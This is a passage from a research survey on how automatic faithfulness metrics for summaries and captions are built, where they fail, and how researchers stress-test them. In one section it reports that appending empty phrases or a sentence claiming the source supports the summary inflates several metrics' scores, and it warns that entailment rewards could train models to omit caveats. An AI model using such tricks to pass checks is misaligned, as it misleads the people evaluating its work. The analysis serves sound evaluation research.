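VeriCite's errors are mostly a word or a phrase, but a false claim can also depend on an unstated chain of reasoning. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, collected such cases in MissciPlus, a dataset of 114 false health claims. Each claim cited a real study, and professional fact-checkers found that the study did not support the claim. Two annotators with biology training linked the claims to the relevant passages in the studies.

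One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19. It cited a 2005 study in which a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with the original SARS virus. The study is sound as far as anyone has shown, and its result is where the claim starts. To get from the result to the claim, a reader has to make three further assumptions:

- a drug that works in cell cultures will work in people
- hydroxychloroquine will have the same effect as chloroquine
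- the virus that causes Covid-19 will respond like its 2003 relative.

The dataset records each of these as a fallacious premise with a named fallacy, such as false equivalence for the second and third. A model that checks the claim must find the passage that seems to support it, find the passages that undermine it, and state the missing assumption. Finding the undermining passages is an unusual task because they may not contradict the claim. For example, to see that a sentence about the researchers using cell cultures undermines the claim, a reader must understand that the claim is about patients.

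Glockner and colleagues first tested fact-checking models trained on scientific claims. The models were 82 to 91 per cent accurate on their usual test sets, but when given the misused studies, they labelled 37 to 56 per cent of the false claims as supported. Their labels hardly changed when a passage also contained information that undermined the claim, which suggests that they were matching subject matter rather than following the argument.

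General-purpose language models did worse at judging whether a claim was true when given relevant passages from the cited study. The researchers first asked each model about a claim without the passages, then asked again with them. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model called true.

| Model | From memory | With passages from the cited study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
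| Llama 3 | 8.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 38.9 |

The models probably did well from memory partly because their training data included published fact-checks. Even so, every model was more likely to accept a claim when shown genuine passages that did not support it. True but out-of-scope context had a similar effect in the question-answering experiment by Wang and colleagues. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, and current models may resist better. But the experiment still points to a risk for any search-augmented model that retrieves the study a false claim misuses.

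Telling a model to look for fallacies did not solve the problem. In a preliminary test, language models reported fallacies in 85 to 99 per cent of the false claims, but also in 78 to 99 per cent of true ones. The prompts had asked which fallacies applied rather than whether any did. GPT-4 Turbo also reconstructed the faulty reasoning better from a short summary in the fact-checkers' articles than from the scientists' own text. With the standard prompt, it identified at least one annotated fallacy in 62 per cent of arguments when given the summaries and 45 per cent when given the original passages. The fact-checkers had already picked out the relevant facts, such as the use of cell cultures, which are scattered through the study among concentrations, incubation times and virus counts.

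## How faithfulness metrics work and what they cannot see

Most of the recent citation checks gave a language model a claim and its source and recorded the model's verdict. Researchers who evaluate summaries have automated the same comparison with several designs since about 2019. Each design determines what can lower a score. A better model makes fewer mistakes about whether a source supports a sentence, but it can still judge only what the procedure gives it.

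### Entailment metrics

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) defined a consistent summary as one that "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document", and most later metrics apply this standard. Their metric, FactCC, is a classifier that compares each summary sentence with the whole source and labels it consistent or inconsistent.

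Ordinary entailment models were only about 52 per cent accurate on this task, where guessing gives 50, so the researchers used a program to generate training examples from sentences in news articles. The program paraphrased some sentences, which kept them consistent with the article, and made others inconsistent by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by reversing a negation. The researchers chose these changes because summarizers at the time mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. FactCC, the model trained on these examples, was 74 per cent accurate.

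Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the earlier failures to length, since entailment models had learned mainly from pairs of single sentences. When one such model received a whole article and a three-sentence summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. SummaC therefore splits both texts. If the source has chunks *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and the output has *N* sentences *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, the score is

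score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ P(*D*ᵢ entails *S*ⱼ)

The program finds the chunk with the highest probability of supporting each output sentence, then averages those probabilities. For the three-sentence summary, the probabilities were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

AlignScore, from 2023, uses the same formula with larger chunks and a model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, showed that its probabilities can be erratic. In their example, the source text gave the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft". A sentence with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same sentence without the comma scored 0.02.

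*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model that checks each sentence and accepts it if at least one source document supports it with a score above 0.5. Across ten datasets, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) was 74.7 per cent, against 75.3 for GPT-4, and it cost about one four-hundredth as much. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, November 2025) still described it as the state of the art for its size.

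| Metric | What it compares each output sentence with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC, 2019 | The whole source | A label for each sentence |
| SummaC, 2021 | Each source sentence | The mean of the highest probabilities |
| AlignScore, 2023 | Each chunk of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) | The mean of the highest probabilities |
| MiniCheck, 2024 | Each source document | Yes or no for each sentence |

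### Questions, claims and judges

Question-answering metrics are less direct. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a consistent summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared many ways of doing this and combined the best components into a metric with four steps:

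1. Select a phrase from the summary to serve as an answer. In their example the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks," and the phrase is "the Bucks".
2. Generate a question that has this answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. Answer the question from the source, which gives "the Rockets".
4. Score how well the two answers match, which in this case gives 0.20.

The metric generates every question from the summary and averages the scores, giving 0 to any question that can't be answered from the source. *QuestEval* (2021) describes a metric that also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, so source material missing from the summary can lower the score.

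Claim-splitting metrics break a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this method on biographies written by language models, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is a simple fraction:

score = supported statements / all statements

Min and colleagues state that FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a statement is not open to reasonable dispute, that every statement is equally important, and that the source does not conflict with itself. They also note that the score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version, repeats all three assumptions.

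*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* still used FActScore in 2026, along with three similar metrics, FaStFact, SAFE and VeriScore. In that study, all four checked statements against outside knowledge rather than the summarized document alone, so they measured factuality more than faithfulness. Splitting sentences into claims may not be worth the expense when the source is already at hand. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost.

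LLM judges replace the fixed procedure with written instructions, but these often contain the same standard. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt defines consistency almost word for word as FactCC does, and a summary scores 5 for consistency if the article fully supports all its claims. Missing information comes under a separate criterion, relevance. A summary that "misses one significant piece of important information" scores 3 for relevance, but so does one with too much filler.

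### What image-text similarity measures

For pictures, the usual equivalent is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built on the joint embeddings of CLIP. If **c** is the caption's embedding and **v** is the image's, then

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. Because CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, a high score means the caption resembles the text people attach to similar-looking pictures.

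CLIPScore works well for literal description. It scored the correct caption higher than a version with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87 per cent of the time. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes, where most of what matters is visible.

CLIPScore did much worse on news captions. People looked at photographs from the New York Times and chose which of two machine-written captions was closer to the published one. CLIPScore matched their choice 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. METEOR, a much older metric that compares a caption's words with those of the published one, matched it 93 per cent of the time.

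CLIPScore succeeded when the picture contained a clue. It matched black-and-white photographs to earlier dates and recognised Muhammad Ali. It failed on a photograph of a room, scoring "The dining room at Elle Decor" above a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The room was on a Junior League house tour, but nobody could have learned that from the picture. METEOR had the advantage of starting with the true caption, which someone checking misleading photographs usually doesn't have.

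The same limit applies to the photograph Roger Stone posted. Suppose the cosine is 0.28 for "a huge crowd at a beach concert in Rio de Janeiro" and 0.27 for "a huge crowd at a beach rally in New Jersey". These invented figures give realistic scores of 0.70 and 0.68. A recognisable hill or flag in the picture could separate the scores further. Without one, the formula has no other input that indicates the place, date or event.

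### Scoring the migraine passage

The migraine passage shows how the text metrics behave. Its source has two sentences, one on the drug's effect in a 12-week trial and one on the loss of the benefit afterwards. The probabilities below are illustrative and don't come from a real model. The last column counts claims as a claim-splitting metric might. The seven claims are the length of the trial, the number of participants, their sex, their age, the fall in migraine days, the size of that fall, and the loss of the benefit.

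| Version | Highest entailment probability for each sentence | Mean | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source, copied in full | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 7 of 7 |
| The changed number | 0.03, 0.99 | 0.51 | 6 of 7 |
| The excerpt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
| The bare claim, read as a result of the trial | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 of 2 |
| The bare claim, read as true of people in general | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |

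The sentence with the changed number correctly scores near 0. FactCC's training data included this kind of error. But the accurate second sentence raises the mean to 0.51, and the claim-splitting score is 0.86.

The excerpt leaves out the loss of the benefit but scores as well as a complete copy of the source. It would also get a perfect score from a question-answering metric like QAFactEval, because every question generated from the excerpt has the same answer in the source. A judge that followed Haldar and colleagues' instructions literally would give it 5 for consistency and perhaps 3 for relevance.

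The score of the bare claim, "The drug cuts migraine days by 20 per cent," depends on how the metric treats generic statements. Under a strict definition, the source does not entail the claim, because the trial could have produced the reported results even if the drug does nothing for younger people. A model trained on examples that treat such sentences as fair paraphrases would accept it. A yes-or-no metric turns a score of 0.90 into a pass and 0.10 into a fail. QAFactEval's method tends to score the claim highly because the answers it selects are names and noun phrases, such as "the drug" and "20 per cent", which match the source. The claim overgeneralizes by using the present tense and leaving out the trial, and the method cannot select either of these as an answer.

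### How the construction creates blind spots

The excerpt scores high because the formula averages sentence scores, so a more accurate entailment model would not lower the result. If every sentence in a summary scores at least 0.99, deleting some of them leaves a mean of at least 0.99. A summary that copied all six facts in a JANUS scenario would score near 1, and so would each of the 62 smaller selections of those facts, including the one with only the three favourable facts.

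MiniCheck's training data reinforces this. Its developers took a claim that a document supports, split it into separate facts, and labelled every combination of those facts as supported. This is correct for entailment, because if two facts are both true, each is true on its own. But it also trains the model to label "the drug cut migraine days" as supported when the claim leaves out "and the benefit disappeared". The developers also created negative examples by deleting sentences from the source, but these train the model to detect missing evidence rather than a caveat missing from the claim.

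The gap matters more when developers use a metric to shape a model's writing. Harary and colleagues describe how developers already use entailment scores as training rewards and to steer a model's choice of words as it writes. Their own system penalises each next word that would take a summary beyond its source, and it made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters about as faithful as one with 8 billion. Adding a caveat to an otherwise accurate summary does little to raise such a score, and can lower it if the caveat is badly worded. A model could learn to leave caveats out, although that would have to be measured.

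Sentences can also mislead in combination. Suppose a news report mentions that a factory leaked solvent in March, that 12 residents fell ill in April, and that doctors traced the illness to contaminated food. A summary reads, "The factory leaked solvent in March. Twelve residents fell ill in April." The source entails both sentences, but most readers would conclude that the solvent made people ill. The formula scores each sentence separately, so their total doesn't depend on their order or on how much text separates them.

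A related weakness, discussed in *TRUE*, is that an average can hide one bad sentence among many good ones. The paper suggests using the lowest score instead. This would reduce the changed-number version's score from 0.51 to 0.03, but it would also reject more texts that are consistent. It would not help with the factory summary, where the lowest score is also near 1.

Taking the highest probability over chunks also means that one supporting chunk is enough to give a sentence a high score, and nothing elsewhere in the source can lower it. If an article reports an accusation in its second paragraph and a full retraction in its thirtieth, a summary that repeats the accusation can still score near 1 on SummaC. FactCC processes the whole source at once, so it could in principle detect the retraction.

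Splitting a source into chunks can remove attribution in the same way. Copilot drew on an interview with a politician and presented his praise of NATO as fact. If such an interview were split, the speaker's name might be in one chunk and his remark in another, and the chunk with the remark would seem to support it as a plain statement. Human checkers can catch opinions presented as fact. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and five were subjective, often because Perplexity had copied someone's opinion from Wikipedia.

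Entailment also excludes implicature by definition. The excerpt suggests that the benefit lasted but doesn't state it. The metric's model might be able to judge that suggestion if it were stated, since a competent entailment model would return a probability near 0 for "The benefit lasted after treatment ended." But the model never evaluates that sentence, because it isn't in the excerpt and no step in the procedure generates it.

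Combining metrics does not solve a problem that all of them share. *TRUE* averaged the scores of two entailment metrics and one question-answering metric. The average separated consistent from inconsistent texts better than any of the three alone, with an area under the ROC curve of 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single metric and 50 for chance. But all three metrics start from the generated text, so the migraine excerpt would score as highly on their average as it does on each one.

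### The case for a narrow standard

The designers of these metrics had good reasons for leaving omissions out. Every summary has to omit most of its source, so a metric that penalised every omission would give its best score to a full copy of the source. In one of their test sets, Fabbri and colleagues applied this reasoning to summaries that Laban and colleagues had counted as inconsistent because of "omission" errors. They relabelled these as consistent because the summaries were mostly accurate extracts. They also avoided generating questions from the source, because that could confuse consistency with relevance.

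People also agree more readily about entailment. Haldar and colleagues compared each of three experts' ratings of the 1,600 summaries with the median of the other two. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.75 for consistency but only 0.42 for relevance. Those experts had revised their ratings in a second round. Without such care, even entailment can be hard to label. Kryściński and colleagues labelled their own test set because crowdworkers agreed too little. Judging whether a text misleads seems harder still, given the low agreement on paltering in *Machine Bullshit*.

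A third reason is that the migraine excerpt could mislead a patient but not a statistician who wants only 12-week results. A metric that compares two texts has no information about their readers, so it is reasonable for its designers to measure something that is the same for every reader.

This is a convincing defence of entailment as a check on individual statements, but it does not justify treating a high score as evidence that a summary can safely replace its source. The name "factual consistency" encourages that interpretation, because most people would not call the excerpt consistent with a source that reports in the next sentence that the benefit was lost.

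The narrow standard can also penalize a writer for preventing a misunderstanding. Suppose a model summarizes Stone's post and adds, correctly, that the picture shows a concert in Rio. Nothing in the post supports that sentence, so it scores near 0, and the summary would score higher without it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found a milder version in summaries of scientific papers. Human summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when the metrics could also use outside knowledge. The paper's explanation is that people add true background on purpose more often than models do.

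### If faithfulness included impressions

One could redefine faithfulness so that the source must support every belief a text gives its reader, not just every sentence. The formula could stay the same, with beliefs in place of sentences. A patient might conclude from the migraine excerpt that the drug cut migraine days by 20 per cent in the trial (0.99) and that the benefit lasts (0.03). The excerpt's score for the patient would then be the mean, 0.51. The statistician forms only the first belief, so for her the excerpt scores 0.99.

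This version would answer the objection that a summary must omit things. Leaving out the number of participants would lower the score only if it gave the reader a false belief, such as that the trial was large. Leaving out the loss of the benefit would lower the score for most patients. Relevance ratings don't make this distinction, so a summary can lose marks for omitting something important even if nobody is misled.

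The drawback is that the score would no longer depend only on the two texts. An evaluator would have to specify the reader and the reader's purpose, and report them with the result. The evaluator would also need a rule for which of the reader's beliefs count. For example, someone might conclude from the excerpt that the drug is already on sale, and it would be unfair to blame the writer for that.

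Scoring sentence by sentence would also stop working. The evaluator would have to consider the whole text at once, because adding one true sentence, such as the one about the lost benefit, can remove a false belief that the rest of the text created. Someone would have to supply the list of beliefs. A language model could propose them, but the metric would then depend on the model's predictions about readers, which would need checking against what real readers conclude.

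Even with a good list of beliefs, merging the two standards into one number would hide which kind of error a text contains. For the patient, the changed-number version and the excerpt would both score 0.51, but an editor would have to correct a figure in the first and restore a missing sentence in the second. Reporting separate scores for how well the statements and the impressions are supported would be more useful.

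## Tests of the metrics on distorted and misleading text

The blind spots described so far follow from how the metrics are built. Researchers have also tested the metrics directly by editing a text and scoring it again. Sensitivity tests make the text wrong and check that the score falls, while invariance tests preserve the meaning and check that the score hardly moves. A metric needs to pass both, because one that lowered its score after every edit would pass every sensitivity test without distinguishing errors from harmless changes.

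### One planted error

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to insert a single error into summaries of news articles. One summary said that two football clubs wanted more "homegrown" players, and a worker changed the word to "foreign". This produced 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a word or phrase. For 693 pairs, the researchers asked for a particular type of error, such as a wrong name, verb, time or place. For the other 196, workers could make any error they liked.

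The table shows two results for the first group. The second column gives the percentage of pairs in which the faulty summary scored lower than its original. The third gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, usually about a different article. Guessing gives about 50 on both.

| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
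|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 |

BARTScore, which measures how likely a summarization model is to generate the summary from the source, ranked over nine in ten pairs correctly but had a low AUC. A planted error usually changes the score less than switching to a summary of a different article does. An editor with one summary and no corrected version to compare it with would therefore learn little from its score.

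Even the first result may overstate how well BARTScore detects errors. The researchers used a version trained on the same news collection that the original summaries came from. Such a model could easily assign a lower probability to any departure from the professional wording, whether or not it introduced an error. BUMP contains only edits that introduce errors, so it cannot distinguish a metric that responds to errors from one that responds to any edit.

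Nearly every metric did worse on errors made from material already in the article than on errors that introduced something new. This suggests the metrics would be poor at detecting false framing, which mostly rearranges what the source contains. Some of the freely chosen errors were also subtle. An article about a burglary mentioned a lift that several businesses used, and a worker changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft". Only four of the 12 metrics scored the original higher than the altered version, compared with nine when another worker changed the lift to a staircase.

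BUMP's list of error types has no category for omission or overgeneralization, and only five of the 196 free edits fell outside the list. Workers had to make a summary unfaithful with a minimal edit, so they changed a word. BUMP therefore contains many summaries like the migraine one with the changed number, but nothing like the excerpt that left out the loss of the benefit.

### Harmless rewrites and empty phrases

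Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how six metrics' scores changed when humans corrected faulty summaries and when GPT-4 made harmless rewrites. Some metrics' scores changed more after a harmless rewrite than after a real correction, and QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when the errors were removed.

Adding an unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the summary's score as much as correcting it would have. This happens with any metric that averages over sentences, so a writer could improve a poor score without removing any falsehoods.

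The researchers then looked for wording common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a metric called UniEval scored such constant phrases, on their own, more than 0.2 higher than actual summaries. Appending one to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a correction did. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4. Adding a sentence asserting that the source supported the summary raised the score to 0.76.

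A judge based on GPT-4o-mini resisted both tricks but sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain a falsehood, each with two summaries: a faithful one that repeated the falsehood and an unfaithful one that gave the true fact. The judge preferred the unfaithful summary 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent when the article was accurate. The 3.1 per cent rate is low, but it applies to the cases in which faithfulness and factuality differ.

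### Seven edits to summaries of long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the invariance test on much longer sources. They used 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, 260 of science fiction stories and 100 answers based on computer science papers. The sources averaged between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

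GPT-4o edited each text in seven ways: replacing words with synonyms, making the text more concise, simplifying sentences, paraphrasing, using a less varied vocabulary, rephrasing statements with negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. For the first six, it was instructed to keep the meaning and leave nothing out.

Most of the metrics cannot process a whole judgment at once. For each sentence in a summary, the researchers therefore retrieved the most similar source sentences, along with some of the sentences around them. They scored the summary sentence against each of these passages, kept the highest score, and averaged the results over the summary. MiniCheck could process the full document. The table gives the mean scores for the legal summaries, where the edits had the largest effects. The two SummaC rows show scores for two versions of the metric, which combine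 sentence scores differently.

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Concise | Simplified | Paraphrased | Less varied | Sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
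| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

BARTScore fell by more than half when GPT-4o only swapped in synonyms. This supports the suspicion that its success on BUMP came partly from reacting to edits of any kind. AlignScore fell by 0.14 after paraphrasing. On the stories and the computer science answers, no edit except negation moved any metric's mean by more than 0.07. Some individual scores moved more than these means show, because rises in some summaries cancel falls in others.

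Negation had the largest effect by far. It roughly halved MiniCheck and UniEval scores on the legal summaries, with a similar effect on the other two sets. Mujahid and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise logically equivalent statements, but many of the negated rewrites were probably not equivalent. In the example they print, GPT-4o changed a description of simulation data as "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming" to generate into "prohibitively inexpensive and time-saving". It also replaced a statement that reliable performance across different fluid flows was an unsolved problem with a claim that ensuring unreliable performance "remains solved".

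The researchers' own check also suggests that many of the rewrites were wrong. An entailment model classified between 54 and 68 per cent of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 5 per cent for any other edit. The researchers argue that sentences can look contradictory in isolation when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, but they had no human labels to confirm this. If many of the rewrites were wrong, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly scored them lower, and the metrics whose scores barely changed on the stories failed, such as AlignScore, which rose from 0.18 to 0.20.

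The concise versions raise the opposite problem. In the printed example, a summary of a science fiction story described women waiting to be sacrificed in a damp room with only rotten mats to sit on, and contrasted them with enslaved men who worked outdoors. The concise version kept the damp room but dropped the mats and the contrast. The entailment check could not detect these omissions because it only tested whether the new sentences contradicted the old summary. MiniCheck's score for the legal summaries stayed at 0.84 when they were made concise. The study counts such stability as a success, but it would be a failure if the edit had removed a caveat that a patient needed.

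Scores could depend more on how much of the source the metric received than on the wording of the summary. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved passage raised AlignScore's mean on the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, a larger change than any edit produced. AlignScore also averaged only 0.18 on the science fiction summaries, which experts had written. A low score on a long document is therefore weak evidence of an error.

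### Adding a false detail to a true description

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) shows that adding a false detail to a correct description of an image often raises image-text similarity, when it should lower it. The researchers start with a short, correct description of a photograph, which they call the anchor, and append one plausible but wrong detail. For a picture containing a log, the anchor might be "log" and the longer version "log and zebras". They call the longer version a half-truth, although that term usually means a statement that is accurate but incomplete.

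If *s*(*I*, *A*) is the similarity between image *I* and anchor *A*, and *A*⁻ is the version with the false detail, then

accuracy = the share of cases in which *s*(*I*, *A*) > *s*(*I*, *A*⁻)

The researchers used language models to write the false details and checked all 1,437 comparisons against the images by hand. On their main set, CLIP scored the correct description higher than the false one in only 34.0 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. It did even worse when the added detail was a relation, such as elephants standing away from a log that they were near.

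| Model | Main set | Added objects or attributes | Added relations | Details by another language model | Web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 67.2 | 66.2 |

The second and third columns of figures break down the main set. NegCLIP and FSC-CLIP are earlier attempts to make CLIP more sensitive to wording, and CS-CLIP is Kargi and colleagues' proposed fix. They trace the weakness to CLIP's training, which matches pictures with whole captions. A model can usually find the right picture by recognising the main objects, so this training does little to teach it whether each detail is correct.

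CS-CLIP also trains on parts of captions. A language model splits each caption into things, such as "brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn", then writes a false counterpart for each, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". During training, the image model learns to score each true part above its false counterpart while still matching whole captions to pictures. The similarity calculation doesn't change.

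A model could pass this test by always scoring shorter text higher. The researchers therefore also added true details, and counted how often a model scored the text with the true detail above the anchor and the text with the false detail below it. CS-CLIP did both in 58.2 per cent of cases on the main set and 42.2 per cent on the web images, which was better than the other models in the table.

The repair works only for details that a picture can disprove, so it would not help with the Woodstock caption. The study does more to undermine the idea that similarity at least handles the visible part of a caption well.

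Embeddings used to compare texts have a related weakness. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on thousands of short passages, each with two altered versions. One was a near-copy with a single wrong fact, such as a beryllium surface where the original had magnesium. The other kept the facts but changed the style. The model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the restyled version in 99.58 per cent of cases. The restyled versions were about five times as long as the originals on average, which made the test harder, but the result is still a good reason not to use embedding similarity to check facts.

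After Adeola trained the model to prefer the faithful rewrites, it did so in 29.37 per cent of cases, up from 0.42 per cent. The new model also penalised missing facts, which made it worse at scoring summaries. The correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. A summary has to leave out most facts, so a useful test for omission must focus on particular ones.

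### Tracing an omitted fact back to the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary reports a chosen fact by changing that fact in the source and leaving the summary alone. A language model should then assign the summary a lower probability if it reports the fact, and about the same probability if it omits the fact.

The model doesn't write anything. It reads the source and assigns a probability to each token of an existing summary, given the source and the summary's earlier tokens. For a summary *S* with *T* tokens and a source *X*, the average log-probability is

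ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × Σₜ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁)

The researchers replace the chosen fact to make an altered source *X*′ and calculate the drop:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact, so the omission score is −Δ. The final score is the average over up to three replacements, which makes it less dependent on any one choice.

This method could detect the misleading excerpt from the migraine passage. Suppose a researcher changes the source to say that the benefit "was unchanged" four weeks after treatment, instead of "had disappeared". The following figures are invented. The average log-probability of a full copy of the original passage might fall from −0.20 to −0.45 (Δ = 0.25). For the excerpt, which stops before that sentence, it might fall from −0.20 to −0.21 (Δ = 0.01). The method would then separate the excerpt from the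 full copy, which the entailment metrics scored the same.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary contained a chosen fact. With up to three replacements, the AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four open-weight models (0.5 is chance). The best competing method reached 0.640. It used an entailment model to check whether the summary supported the chosen fact, which reverses the usual direction. The researchers adapted several of the competing methods themselves, so the gap may exaggerate the advantage.

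Two controls suggest that the score depends on the relevant part of the source. When the researchers gave each summary a replacement meant for a different example, the AUC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage also gave results near chance. But deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it with a single alternative, so carefully chosen alternatives may not be worth the effort.

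The method's main weakness is that rewording the source can also change the score. In one example, replacing "simple" with "complex" affected the summary that contained the fact more than the one that omitted it, as intended. But replacing "simple" with "straightforward", which hardly changes the meaning, affected the summary that omitted the fact more. The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting the average effect of harmless rewordings. The AUC then fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 on the 76 pairs with usable rewordings, slightly below the reversed entailment check. Much of the original advantage may therefore come from matching words.

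The test set is also small, with 80 pairs, and an automatic check found construction faults in 12 of them, although leaving those out changed the results little. Many of the "omissions" made the wording vaguer instead of deleting anything. For example, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". This is closer to dropping a qualification than to leaving out a whole sentence, as in the migraine excerpt, and a missing sentence ought to be easier to detect.

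Someone must also choose which fact to test. The method would report a missing participant count and a missing mention of the lost benefit in the same way, without indicating which one a patient needed to know. It could still be useful where the important facts are known in advance, as with a drug's side effects or the conditions of a loan.

### How sound are the human labels?

Most tests of metrics depend on human labels, and not every summary has one correct label. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) define a summary as ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts. One of their examples reports that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source doesn't support this sentence if it means that Trump commented on both subjects, but does if it means that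 Merkel spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit. The researchers list 16 types of ambiguity and argue that evaluators should identify ambiguous summaries before scoring faithfulness.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels 2,044 summary sentences in a dataset called VeriGray. In this dataset, at least, background knowledge causes more disagreement than grammar does. About 9 per cent of the sentences needed outside knowledge to verify, while fewer than 1 per cent were ambiguous in their wording. For example, one source reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won a green jacket six times, and a summary credited him with six Masters titles. That is true, but readers can confirm it from the source only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

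Even with those uncertain sentences removed, the metrics missed many errors. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck caught 25.7 per cent of the unfaithful sentences, and GPT-5 caught 71.0 per cent. The researchers had used GPT-5, along with other models, to find possible mistakes in the labels, which may have raised GPT-5's score a little.

One of VeriGray's labelling rules allows annotators to accept a summary that states as fact what the source quotes a named speaker as saying. Copilot's unattributed praise of NATO would count as faithful under this rule, although the broadcasters' journalists marked it as a failure. A metric that matched VeriGray's labels perfectly would therefore miss this kind of error.

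Labels for whole summaries may also be more lenient than their definitions. Most benchmarks define a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then compared each benchmark's overall labels with the lowest sentence verdict, which represents the strict rule, and with the average verdict, which gives partial credit.

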